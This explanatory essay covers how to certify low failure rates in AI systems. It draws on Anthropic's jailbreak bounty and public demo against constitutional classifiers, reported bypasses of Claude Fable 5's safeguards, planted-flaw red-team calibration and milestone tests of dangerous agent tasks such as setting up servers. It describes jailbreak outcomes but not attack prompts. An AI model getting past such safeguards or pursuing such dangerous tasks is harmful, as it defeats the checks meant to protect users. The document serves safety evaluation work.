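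Anthropic ran an unusually well-documented campaign to test its *constitutional classifiers*, filters that block dangerous content in a model's inputs and outputs. It asked red-teamers to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that 800 people applied to join the red-team campaign and Anthropic invited 405, based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. An estimated 183 actively took part, spending about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for an approach that worked on all ten forbidden questions. The red-teamers submitted 113 reports, but none got answers to all ten, even when the answers needed only half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

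If we treat the 183 people as independent random draws, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 1.6% of similar people would find a universal jailbreak under the same terms. That assumption is doubtful, since Anthropic chose the participants and they set their own hours. The filters also let some harmful information through, and at least four reports succeeded even on the most resistant question.

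The clean record also depends on what counts as part of the system. One report seemed to succeed on every question, but Sharma and colleagues traced this to an error in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. They didn't count it against the filters, but someone certifying the whole product would have to, because users received the text. Counting it as one success among 183 people raises the limit from 1.6% to 2.6%.

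In February 2025 Anthropic put a different version of the system online for a week and invited the public to attack it, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. Then four participants did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

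The two results are compatible. If about one participant in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, there is a 58% chance that 183 participants will find none. At the bounty's upper limit of 1.6%, about five of 339 participants would succeed, so the demo's result is consistent with that limit, though it would have surprised anyone who took the bounty as proof that no universal jailbreak existed.

This comparison is only rough because the two tests differed in several ways. The demo used a different system and different questions, and anyone could take part. Participants also got faster feedback, from an automated grader that checked whether an answer was detailed enough, but they worked an average of about 11 hours each, compared with 26 in the bounty.

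Anthropic's chart gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first question, so this participant count may leave out people who tried and failed at the start. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* refers to four winning teams, and the winner with the universal jailbreak was a team of two, so the independent units were not always individuals.

Whether a campaign finds a failure also depends on when it stops. If Anthropic had closed the demo after five days, it would have had a second clean record, with hundreds of participants and no winner, for the same system that failed on the sixth day.

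### Newer campaigns

Anthropic later replaced these filters, and its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts on the new system, which found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. It gives the rate as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which is one divided by 198,000. This fairly summarizes the campaign, but it can't be read as a failure rate, because the attempts were neither independent nor drawn from a stated distribution.

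The absence of a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence of progress than it looks. Participants in the 2025 demo found one in about 3,700 hours. If the new system were no harder to break, and discoveries came at a constant rate, 1,700 hours of testing would still turn up none about 63% of the time. Anthropic has other reasons to think the new filters are better, including a lower rate of high-risk vulnerabilities than in its earlier tests.

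Outside testers also took part. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank HackerOne for supporting the red-teaming, and the UK and US government AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing "various versions" of the system. Tests of earlier versions don't count toward the final version's test record.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), published on 9 June, drew on internal and external red-teaming and described breaking its cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Three days later the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

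Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the bypass minor because it produced only routine security work that several weaker models could also do. The bypass is a failure if the test counts any task the safeguards are supposed to block, but by Anthropic's account it isn't one if the test counts only help beyond what other models offer. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model by 30 June.

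A second dispute from the same week had the same cause. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its launch. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, public information.

Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. A developer that set a threshold on such a score before a campaign would have the yes-or-no result needed for a certificate.

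The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It therefore also measures how long testers take to find them. For biological misuse, expert testers needed about 40 times as long to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. That is a real improvement, even though they broke both.

### Measuring a team with planted failures

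Red-teaming is still worth doing, because a targeted search can find failures far faster than random sampling. Suppose the assistant recommends an overdose on one ordinary prompt in ten million. Random testing would take about ten million prompts on average to find one such failure, while a red-teamer who suspects the right weakness might find one in an afternoon.

A red-team search that finds nothing can be good evidence, depending on how likely the team was to find a failure if there was one. The developer can estimate this likelihood by giving the team systems with planted or known flaws. A team that finds 95% of those flaws and then finds nothing in the real system provides much stronger evidence than a team that finds 20%, even if both worked the same number of hours.

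Contests with prepared challenges show how much this chance can vary. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest in which 217 active players attempted 11 challenges. About 98% solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one. A failed search by one such player would therefore nearly rule out a flaw as easy as the first challenge. For a flaw as hard as the last, the developer would need eight players working independently to bring the chance that all miss it below 5%.

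Anthropic's demo gives a harder standard. If one participant in 339 can find a particular universal jailbreak, a group of 183 has only a 42% chance of finding it. If such a group finds nothing, even after thousands of hours of testing, that is weak evidence that the system has no flaws this hard to find.

With enough planted flaws, a developer can even support a claim that no real flaw of a certain kind exists. Suppose the developer plants 19 flaws, and the team finds all 19 and nothing else. If the system also had a real flaw that was exactly as hard to find, the team would have missed only that one out of 20. A single missed flaw is equally likely to be any of the 20, so the chance of missing only the real one is at most 1 in 20. A developer who certifies only if the team finds every planted flaw therefore has at most a 5% chance of certifying a system with a real flaw of this kind. If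 the rule lets the team miss one planted flaw, the developer must plant 39 to keep the same 5% limit.

No finite number of tests can show by itself that a system never fails. Planting flaws supports a stronger conclusion only if we assume that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. That assumption may not hold, because a developer can plant only the kinds of flaw it can imagine, and the real flaws that survive until a final test are probably the ones that nobody imagined. The method also requires that the red team can't tell which flaws are planted, and that the developer removes them afterwards without changing anything else.

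Flaws that outsiders discovered in earlier versions make a better test, especially if the developer's own red team missed them, because they show what such a team can miss. But once a flaw is public, the red-teamers may have read about it, in which case finding it again doesn't show that they could have discovered it themselves. The developer can reduce this problem by using flaws that outsiders reported privately and that the team has never seen. If the team then finds a new flaw in the real system, the developer has to fix it and test again.

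## From single tests to multi-step tasks and large deployments

The pharmacy assistant answered 3,000 test prompts without a failure, which puts its failure rate at 0.1% at most. At a million answers a day, it could still fail about 1,000 times a day, or once every minute and a half.

If the tolerated failure rate is ε, the chance of at least one failure in N independent answers can be as high as 1−(1−ε)^N. For a tolerated rate of 0.1%, this chance reaches 95% at N = 2,995. Certifying a 0.1% rate with 95% confidence takes the same number of clean tests, because both calculations solve 1−(1−ε)^N = 0.95 for N. At a million answers a day, the assistant gives 2,995 answers in a little over four minutes.

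The average number of failures, N·ε, is the same whether or not the failures are independent. If a manufacturer recalls a medicine and thousands of customers ask about it on the same day, the assistant may give all of them the same wrong answer. The limit of 1,000 a day still holds as a long-run average, but there could be 30,000 failures on one day of the month and none on the others.

### Working back from an acceptable number of failures

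If the developer can accept an average of m failures in N answers, the tolerated rate is m/N. Certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes about 3N/m tests without a failure. To certify an average of at most one failure, the developer needs about three times as many tests as the deployment has answers. By mid-2025, users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University page *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Certifying an average of at most one failure a day would have taken about 7.5 billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of ChatGPT's traffic.

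The acceptable number depends on how much harm a failure does. For an assistant that gives a million answers a day, the developer might choose these limits:

| Kind of failure | Acceptable average | Tolerated rate | Clean tests at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | 100 a day | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrong but harmless statement about a medicine | 1 a day | 1 in a million | 3 million |
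| Dangerous dose | 1 a year | 1 in 365 million | 1.1 billion |

One set of tests can check for all three kinds of failure, but if it finds none, the limit on the failure rate is the same for each kind. After 3,000 prompts with no failures, the limit is 0.1% for both dangerous doses and wrong opening hours, even if everyone involved expects dangerous doses to be far rarer.

These limits are averages, and the actual number will often be higher. With an average of ten failures a year, about 42% of years will have eleven or more. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of no more than ten in a year has to keep the average below about 6.2, if the failures are independent.

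Aviation engineers work backwards in the same way. Their current target is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness puts the rate in the statistics behind that target at about four. If a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of the target, or one per billion hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes classes of failure by what a whole fleet will experience. Under its *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), an "extremely remote" failure may occur a few times in the total life of all airplanes of a type, and an "extremely improbable" one is not expected to occur at all. At one per billion hours, a fleet that flies 100 million hours has about a 10% chance of experiencing any particular failure of this kind. For less serious "major" failures,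 an encyclopedia article on the FAA's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1*, gives a limit of one per 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the rate for catastrophic ones.

Aviation engineers divide the target by 100 because they analyse each possible failure separately. A developer who tests the whole assistant doesn't need to divide it, since a clean record already puts an upper bound on the total rate of all failures the grader can recognise.

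A second safeguard can reduce the number of tests needed. If a pharmacist reviews every answer about doses and catches 99% of the dangerous ones, the assistant's own tolerated error rate can be 100 times higher, and certifying it takes 11 million tests instead of 1.1 billion. But the plausibility that led the assistant to give a wrong answer may also lead a tired reviewer to accept it. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the FAA tells aircraft designers to assume that other failures will follow the first one on the same flight, unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable.

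The developer can also release the assistant in stages and count its real answers as further tests, provided that someone checks them all. Suppose each stage is as large as the whole record so far. If the record has probability x of containing no failures, so does the next stage, so the chance of a clean record followed by a stage with a failure is x(1−x), which is at most 25% whatever the true failure rate. To keep this chance below 5%, the developer must limit each stage to one seventh of the record so far, which is only 428 answers after 3,000 clean prompts.

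### Tasks in which every step must go right

Suppose the assistant can also place orders, and each order takes 20 steps. If it fails on at most 0.1% of steps, at most 2% of orders contain a failure, by the union bound.

To certify an error rate of at most 0.1% per order, the developer could test either 60,000 separate steps or 3,000 whole orders, which contain the same number of steps. Testing whole orders is safer because the assistant has to deal with the results of its own earlier actions, such as a half-filled form, rather than starting each step from a situation the tester prepared.

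### Dangerous tasks and the milestone method

Developers also test whether AI agents can complete dangerous tasks, such as setting up their own servers. The agent has to succeed at every step, so each extra step makes the dangerous result less likely. Because success is what the tester fears, a clean record is one with no successes.

Testing an agent on such tasks from start to finish reveals little if it nearly always gets stuck early. Phuong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, therefore divided each task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. They set up the situation the agent would face at the start of each milestone, ran the agent from there ten times, and multiplied the milestones' results together.

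Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe the results for one of these tasks, "Implement paper", which has four milestones. Two early Gemini models each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. From these 40 failed runs, Phuong and colleagues reported that the chance of completing the task in one trial was below one in 2,700. Using only runs of the whole task, they would have needed almost 10,000 failures to support that figure at 97.5% confidence.

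The figure is the upper end of a Bayesian credible interval. The calculation first assumes that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at each milestone, then updates on the ten failures. A certificate can't rely on that assumption, but it can also use multiplication.

The obvious way is to compute a limit for each milestone and multiply the four. For all four limits to hold together at 97.5% confidence, each gets a quarter of δ, which makes each limit 39.8% and their product one in 40. This is wasteful because it allows for very bad luck at all four milestones at once. The better way is to treat the 40 runs as one record. If the milestones have success rates p₁ to p₄, the chance that all 40 runs fail is

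(1−p₁)^10·(1−p₂)^10·(1−p₃)^10·(1−p₄)^10

At 97.5% confidence, we can rule out any combination of failure rates that would give less than a 2.5% chance of seeing no failures in the tests. Among the remaining combinations, the product p₁·p₂·p₃·p₄ is largest when each rate is 8.8%, which makes it about one in 16,600.

### What a failed attempt erases

An agent in use may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts the 40 failed runs cover if the chance of ever completing the task must stay below 1%. They count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. The answer depends on what the agent loses when an attempt fails:

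- If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record covers 169 attempts.
- If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the record covers 10 attempts.

In the first case, the agent needs four successes in a row. Within 169 attempts, such a run can start at any of the first 166. The probability of a run starting at any given one of these is at most 1 in 16,600, so by the union bound, the probability of at least one run is at most 1%.

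In the second case, the agent needs four successes at any point in its attempts. Ten attempts contain 210 different sets of four. With a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

For a success rate p at each of k milestones, and B attempts, the chance of completing the task is roughly

- B·p^k if every failure sends the agent back to the start
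- (B·p)^k/k! if the agent keeps its progress

These approximations hold when there are many attempts but completion is still unlikely. The first counts the places where an unbroken run could start, and the second counts the ways to choose k attempts out of B, which is close to B^k/k!. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk under the first approximation and multiplies it by 16 under the second. An agent with an 8.8% success rate at every milestone has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts if failures reset the task, but over 99.9% if it keeps its progress.

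The limit of 169 attempts is slightly lower than necessary, because the union bound counts starting points that the agent can't use. An agent that passes the first milestone and fails at the second has used two attempts on one false start. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used a computer to check every combination of success rates that the record can't rule out, and showed that the risk stays below 1% up to 185 attempts. At 186 attempts, the risk exceeds 1% if the success rates all equal 8.8%.

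More test runs help far more if failures reset the task. The table gives the number of attempts covered for the same 1% risk and 97.5% confidence:

| Clean record | Attempts covered if failures reset the task | Attempts covered if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 milestones, 10 runs each | 8 | 4 |
| 4 milestones, 5 runs each | 15 | 6 |
| 4 milestones, 10 runs each | 169 | 10 |
| 4 milestones, 20 runs each | 2,427 | 19 |
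| 4 milestones, 40 runs each | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 milestones, 10 runs each | 222,455 | 31 |

Real tasks can be of either type. If an agent tries to deceive an employee over the phone and says something suspicious, the employee may hang up, and the agent has to start again with someone else. But if it is setting up a server, the software it has installed usually remains after the next step fails. Much of what agents do on computers is like the second example, so the smaller numbers are probably the better guide unless the developer can show that failures erase progress.

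Many tasks have checkpoints that save progress at only some milestones. Suppose the developer wants to keep the risk below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, with four milestones and the same confidence. The developer needs about 1,200 failed runs if every failure resets the task, and about 16 million if the agent keeps all its progress. If the only checkpoint comes after the third milestone, the developer needs about 7,950, all on the first three milestones. Tests of the fourth would add almost nothing, because an agent with a million attempts may get past a single milestone even if it rarely succeeds there.

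### When prepared tests understate the risk

All these numbers depend on the assumption that, whatever has happened so far in a real campaign, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than its chance from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the tests don't check it.

They show with an example that matching average success rates isn't enough. Suppose a task has two milestones, and an agent passes each one if and only if the target is running an outdated program, which 10% of targets do. Tests of each milestone on fresh targets will find a 10% success rate, so multiplying the two rates gives a 1% chance that the agent completes the task in two attempts. The true chance is 10%, because an agent that passes the first milestone has found an outdated target and will also pass the second.

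If we allow any such connection between milestones, multiplication gains nothing, because the chance of passing all four in one pass is limited only by the smallest of the four success rates. The 40 failed runs would support a limit of 8.8%, or about one in 11, instead of one in 16,600. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a similar result by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) for software components. If a system fails only when all its components fail, and those failures may be connected in any way, testing the components separately is no better than testing the whole system.

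The milestones must also be the only route to the goal. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked this on ten tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could sometimes complete, such as finding a bug in a program and using the corrected output in a calculation. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times from situations the agent had reached itself.

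The milestone method worked well when a run counted as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate result in the expected order. The measured success rate was outside the method's 97.5% interval for only one task. When any run with the right final answer counted, the rate was outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, always above it. In a task about quantities of freon, the method's upper limit was 65%, but the agent got the right answer in 91% of runs. The agents often found solutions that skipped or reordered the milestones.

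Two of the seven differences are small enough to be chance, since each success rate comes from only 100 runs. But the general pattern is clear, even though Højmark and colleagues chose tasks that suited the method. These errors are a problem for someone who wants an upper limit on a dangerous ability, because they make the estimate too low.

Phuong and colleagues also had a fallback for tasks where milestones gave no estimate, and it did even worse. A human expert goes through the model's possible next actions, starting with the most probable, and picks the first that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number i on the list, the method multiplies its estimate by 1/(i(i+1)). The estimate falls by at least half at every step, even if almost any action would have worked. In one very easy task, the agent had to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it. The agent succeeded in 96%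 of runs, but the method estimated 0.4%, which is what it gives when the expert picks the first action on the list eight times in a row.

An agent can also fail in a test for reasons that won't apply in use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many evaluations. It also describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which the UK's AI Security Institute underestimated what models could do because the models refused to continue. If half the runs at each milestone in the "Implement paper" record had failed because of a broken tool, only five at each would count as evidence. If failures reset the task, the record would then cover 15 attempts instead of 169.

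Test budgets can have the same effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that most evaluations limit how much computation an agent may use, and that raising this limit changes how difficult a task the agent can complete. A clean record from runs with a small budget therefore gives no upper bound on the failure rate when an attacker pays for a larger one.

The developer can avoid most of these assumptions by testing whole tasks from the start, much as Wang and colleagues sampled whole conversations. But this would require the 10,000 or so runs that the milestone method was meant to save.

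### Answers before the first unsafe one

For a task with a single milestone, the remaining question is how many tries the first success will take. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, study this for prompts, counting an unsafe answer as the success. For each prompt, they predict a number L such that the model's first unsafe answer should come no earlier than answer number L for at least 90% of new prompts.

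If every answer to a prompt is unsafe with probability 0.1%, independently, L is 106, because the chance that 105 answers in a row are safe is just over 90%. But the probability differs from prompt to prompt, and for many prompts it is too low to measure directly. Davidov and colleagues therefore work in three steps:

1. They sample many answers to one set of prompts and train a second model to predict when the first unsafe answer will come.
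2. They take a separate set of prompts and check how often an unsafe answer comes earlier than predicted.
3. They lower the predictions until they estimate that this happens for at most 10% of prompts.

Checking a prediction of 1,000 can take 1,000 answers, so testers check only a random selection of prompts. A prompt with a larger prediction is less likely to be selected, but it counts for more if it is. Testers must set these selection probabilities before seeing any answers.

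The guarantee requires prompts to be drawn independently from one distribution, but answers to the same prompt may depend on each other. The guarantee could therefore cover an attacker who rewrites the prompt after every refusal, as long as the developer runs the same attack when checking the predictions. The whole sequence of attempts counts as one test, as with red-teamers.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on about 99,000 sentences from a public collection. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, the first half of each sentence to complete, and used an automatic classifier to label toxic completions. The experiment took about 30 million completions. The final predictions held for close to 90% of new prompts at every sampling budget they tried, but toxicity was measured only by the classifier.

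The 90% is an average over all prompts. If the pharmacy picked out the prompts with the largest predictions and let the assistant answer those without review, the guarantee would no longer apply, because the predictions could be wrong more often in that group.

A guarantee for 90% of prompts also allows many failures in a large deployment. Out of a million prompts, 100,000 could produce an unsafe answer earlier than predicted. The developer could ask for 99.9% instead, but the theorem subtracts a margin for chance. With about 20,000 prompts for checking, as in the experiment, the margin is at least 3.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 21 million prompts.

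## How much prior evidence can add to a failure-free record

A developer usually knows more about a system than its test record shows, such as how it was built and how earlier versions behaved. Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate before testing. Bayes' theorem multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that failure rate would produce the observed record, then rescales the results to add up to one. The result, called the *posterior*, gives the probability that this particular system is good enough, which a certificate does not.

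### Starting from a uniform prior

The simplest prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. We can work out its consequences without calculus. Let p be a random point between 0 and 1, let each test be another random point, and count a test as a failure if its point is below p. Then n tests without a failure means that p is the lowest of n+1 random points. Each point is equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability is 1/(n+1). In the same way, the probability of n+m passes in a row is 1/(n+m+1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m tests all pass, given that the first n did:

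(n+1)/(n+m+1)

With m = 1, this is (n+1)/(n+2), so the expected failure rate after n clean tests is 1/(n+2), a result known as the *rule of succession*. With m = n, the chance is (n+1)/(2n+1), which is barely more than one half. After 3,000 clean prompts, the pharmacy assistant's expected failure rate is one in 3,002, and the next 3,000 prompts have about an even chance of including a failure.

With the uniform prior, the failure-free tests also give a 95% probability that p is below 0.1%, which is almost the same as the classical limit. An assessor who actually believed this prior could therefore read "95% confident" as "95% probable". But the prior is a strange one to believe, because before any tests it gives a 50% probability that the assistant fails more than half the time and a 99.9% probability that it fails more than once in 1,000 cases.

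The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. Although both priors are meant to represent ignorance, switching to the Jeffreys prior halves the expected failure rate for the same record, to one in 6,002, and raises the chance of another 3,000 clean prompts to 71%.

### Why a short test can't support a very low rate

Littlewood and Strigini did the same calculation for a program that runs continuously. They assumed a constant failure rate λ per hour and treated all values of λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the posterior density of λ is t₀·e^(−λt₀). A program with rate λ survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt), and averaging this over the posterior gives

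t₀/(t₀ + t)

After running for any length of time without a failure, the program has an even chance of running that long again without one. For an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, it must first run for 10⁹ hours (about 114,000 years) without a failure. Higher confidence requires a record much longer than the period ahead. For a 99% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, the program needs 99,000 hours without a failure.

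A more favourable prior reduces these numbers, so Littlewood and Strigini asked how favourable it would have to be. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure and is required to have an even chance of surviving a million hours. They used gamma distributions, a standard family of priors. One prior that meets the requirement after the test already gave a 45.8% chance before it, so the test added only about four percentage points. Another gave 49.9% beforehand. They concluded that someone who believes in a very low failure rate after a short test must have almost believed in it already.

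How much prior evidence can add depends partly on the shape of the prior. Suppose an assessor thinks a program has a 10% chance of being nearly perfect and a 90% chance of failing about once in 100 hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability that it is nearly perfect is over 99.9%. But if the worse possibility is one failure in 10,000 hours, the same test raises that probability to only 11%. A short test can therefore greatly raise an assessor's confidence if the assessor has already ruled out every failure rate between nearly perfect and obviously bad. The test can't rule those rates out, so the assessor needs some other reason to exclude them.

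Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They noted that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the grader can be trusted, and more tests don't resolve it.

### Redundant versions

Engineers often make hardware more reliable by running several copies of a part. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Three teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three runs in 10¹². At one run per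 second, the system will fail about once in 90 million hours, although nobody has tested any version for more than a few months.

If the three versions all fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help, and the system fails about once every 12 days. The claim therefore depends on the versions failing independently, which testers would have to establish by looking for joint failures. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If those failures were independent, the system would fail at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If joint failures instead occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the system fails over 300 times as often. Testers would still have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure in a test lasting 100 years.

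A mathematical model of the dependence doesn't solve the problem either, because the rate of joint failures adds to the system's failure rate without being multiplied by any other small number. To show that the system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, testers must show that joint failures are at least that rare, which is as hard as testing a single program to that standard.

In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, described by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, which can make versions fail together even if the teams that wrote them never influenced each other. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random 10% of those and on no others. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Independence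 would predict that a given pair fails together on one input in a million, but the pair actually fails together on one in 10,000.

### Taking the worst prior that fits the evidence

Few assessors can justify a complete prior, but many could defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this goal". Strigini, Zhao, Salako, Povyakalo and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor commits to one or two such statements, and the analysis uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Salako and Zhao used this method for correlated tests.

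Suppose the assessor gives probability θ to the failure rate being at or below a goal g, which is stricter than the tolerated rate ε. If testing finds no failures, the worst prior has only two possible rates. It puts all of θ exactly at g, because a good system with a higher rate is less likely to produce a clean record. It puts the remaining 1−θ just above ε, because those are the unacceptable systems that are hardest to expose. After n clean tests, the probability that the system is acceptable is then at least

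θ·(1−g)^n / (θ·(1−g)^n + (1−θ)·(1−ε)^n)

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately

n = ln(19·(1−θ)/θ)/(ε − g)

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars and compared their results with a 2016 estimate by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the classical formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that they are at least as safe.

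Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times safer than human drivers. The table shows their results for priors of 10% and 90%, along with results from the same formula for two other priors and for the pharmacy assistant. For the assistant, the tolerated rate is 0.1% and the goal is one failure in 100,000.

| Prior probability that the system meets the goal | Miles without a death | Prompts without a failure |
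|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5,191 |
| 50% | 273 million | 2,973 |
| 90% | 69 million | 755 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Classical bound, no prior | 275 million | 2,995 |

A 50% prior requires about as much testing as the classical bound, and a weaker prior requires more. The 90% prior reduces the required testing by about 200 million miles, but the remaining 69 million miles only raise the probability that the car is acceptable from 90% to 95%. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no testing. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's argument, since most of the final confidence came from the prior.

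The method also never supports a claim stricter than the goal, however long the clean record becomes. The assessor said nothing about rates below g, so the worst prior gives them no probability. The worst prior also depends on the claim being tested. The prior least favourable to one claim, such as "the failure rate is below ε", can be too optimistic for another, such as a claim about the expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it for the second claim can err on the unsafe side.

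### The probability that a system has no faults

An assessor might instead give a probability that the system has no faults, called its *probability of perfection*. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is the claim that evidence of good engineering practice supports. Careful design and checking aim to remove every fault, so they may make it more likely that none remain. But they provide little evidence of whether a program that does contain faults fails once in 10,000 hours or once in a million.

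Even a modest probability of perfection helps a great deal with long-term predictions. With the uniform prior, the chance of surviving a future 100 times as long as the past record is only about 1%. With a 50% probability of perfection, it can't be much below 50%, because a perfect program survives forever. The table gives the chance of a failure-free future in the worst case for each prior, after a long record with no failures:

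| Prior probability of perfection | Future as long as the record | Future 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 11% |
| 50% | 83% | 52% |
| 90% | 97% | 91% |

We calculated these figures by putting the rest of the prior on the single failure rate that gives the most pessimistic prediction. For the longer future, that rate is much lower and would rarely have caused a failure during testing. The clean record therefore adds at most two percentage points to the figures in the last column, and the rest comes from the prior.

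Perfection in this sense is implausible for a language model that picks its words at random, because the softmax gives every possible answer some probability. An assessor would have to set a very low failure rate as the goal instead. Zhao and colleagues do something similar for cars, assuming that no car can have a rate below one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail however good the software is.

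This floor has little effect until a death occurs, after which its effect is large. With the 90% prior, showing that the death rate is within a limit of 4.12 per billion miles takes about 186 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.88 billion if there is one. With a uniform prior, one death raises the requirement much less, from about 730 million miles to 1.15 billion.

A death changes which prior is worst. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the floor, because a car that good would almost never have been involved in a death. The death therefore counts very heavily against the car being good. If the assessor had allowed that the car might be perfect, the worst prior would put the whole 90% on perfection, and a single death would reduce it to zero. An assessor can avoid this only by justifying a further statement, for example that much of the 90% belongs to rates not far below the goal.

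### What the driving record shows by 2026

When Kalra and Paddock made their estimate, 275 million driverless miles was far out of reach. By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It doesn't report deaths as a separate category, so we can't assume that there were none. The table shows what this mileage would support at 95% with no fatal crash and with one, compared with the human figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

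| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Classical upper limit per 100 million miles | Upper limit with the 90% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 6.9 |

By the classical method, even a record with no fatal crashes would fall just short of showing that the cars are as safe as the average human driver. With the 90% prior, the same record would show that they are almost four times safer. After one fatal crash, however, that prior would support only an upper limit six times higher than the human rate. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

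The evidence is much stronger for less extreme outcomes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes where about 58 were expected. If we treat the crashes as independent, we can say with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is at most about 13% of the human rate. We don't need a prior, because human drivers have these crashes often enough for the difference to be obvious. The count could be slightly low, since Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

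These are a company's figures about its own cars, but an independent analysis also found a large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, removed duplicate and trivial reports from the federal crash data for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate rates for other companies.

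This evidence does not certify a particular car, because Waymo pools the miles from many software releases and compares only driving on surface streets in cities without much snow. If one release had driven a tenth of the miles without a death, the classical upper limit for that release alone would be 11 deaths per 100 million miles.

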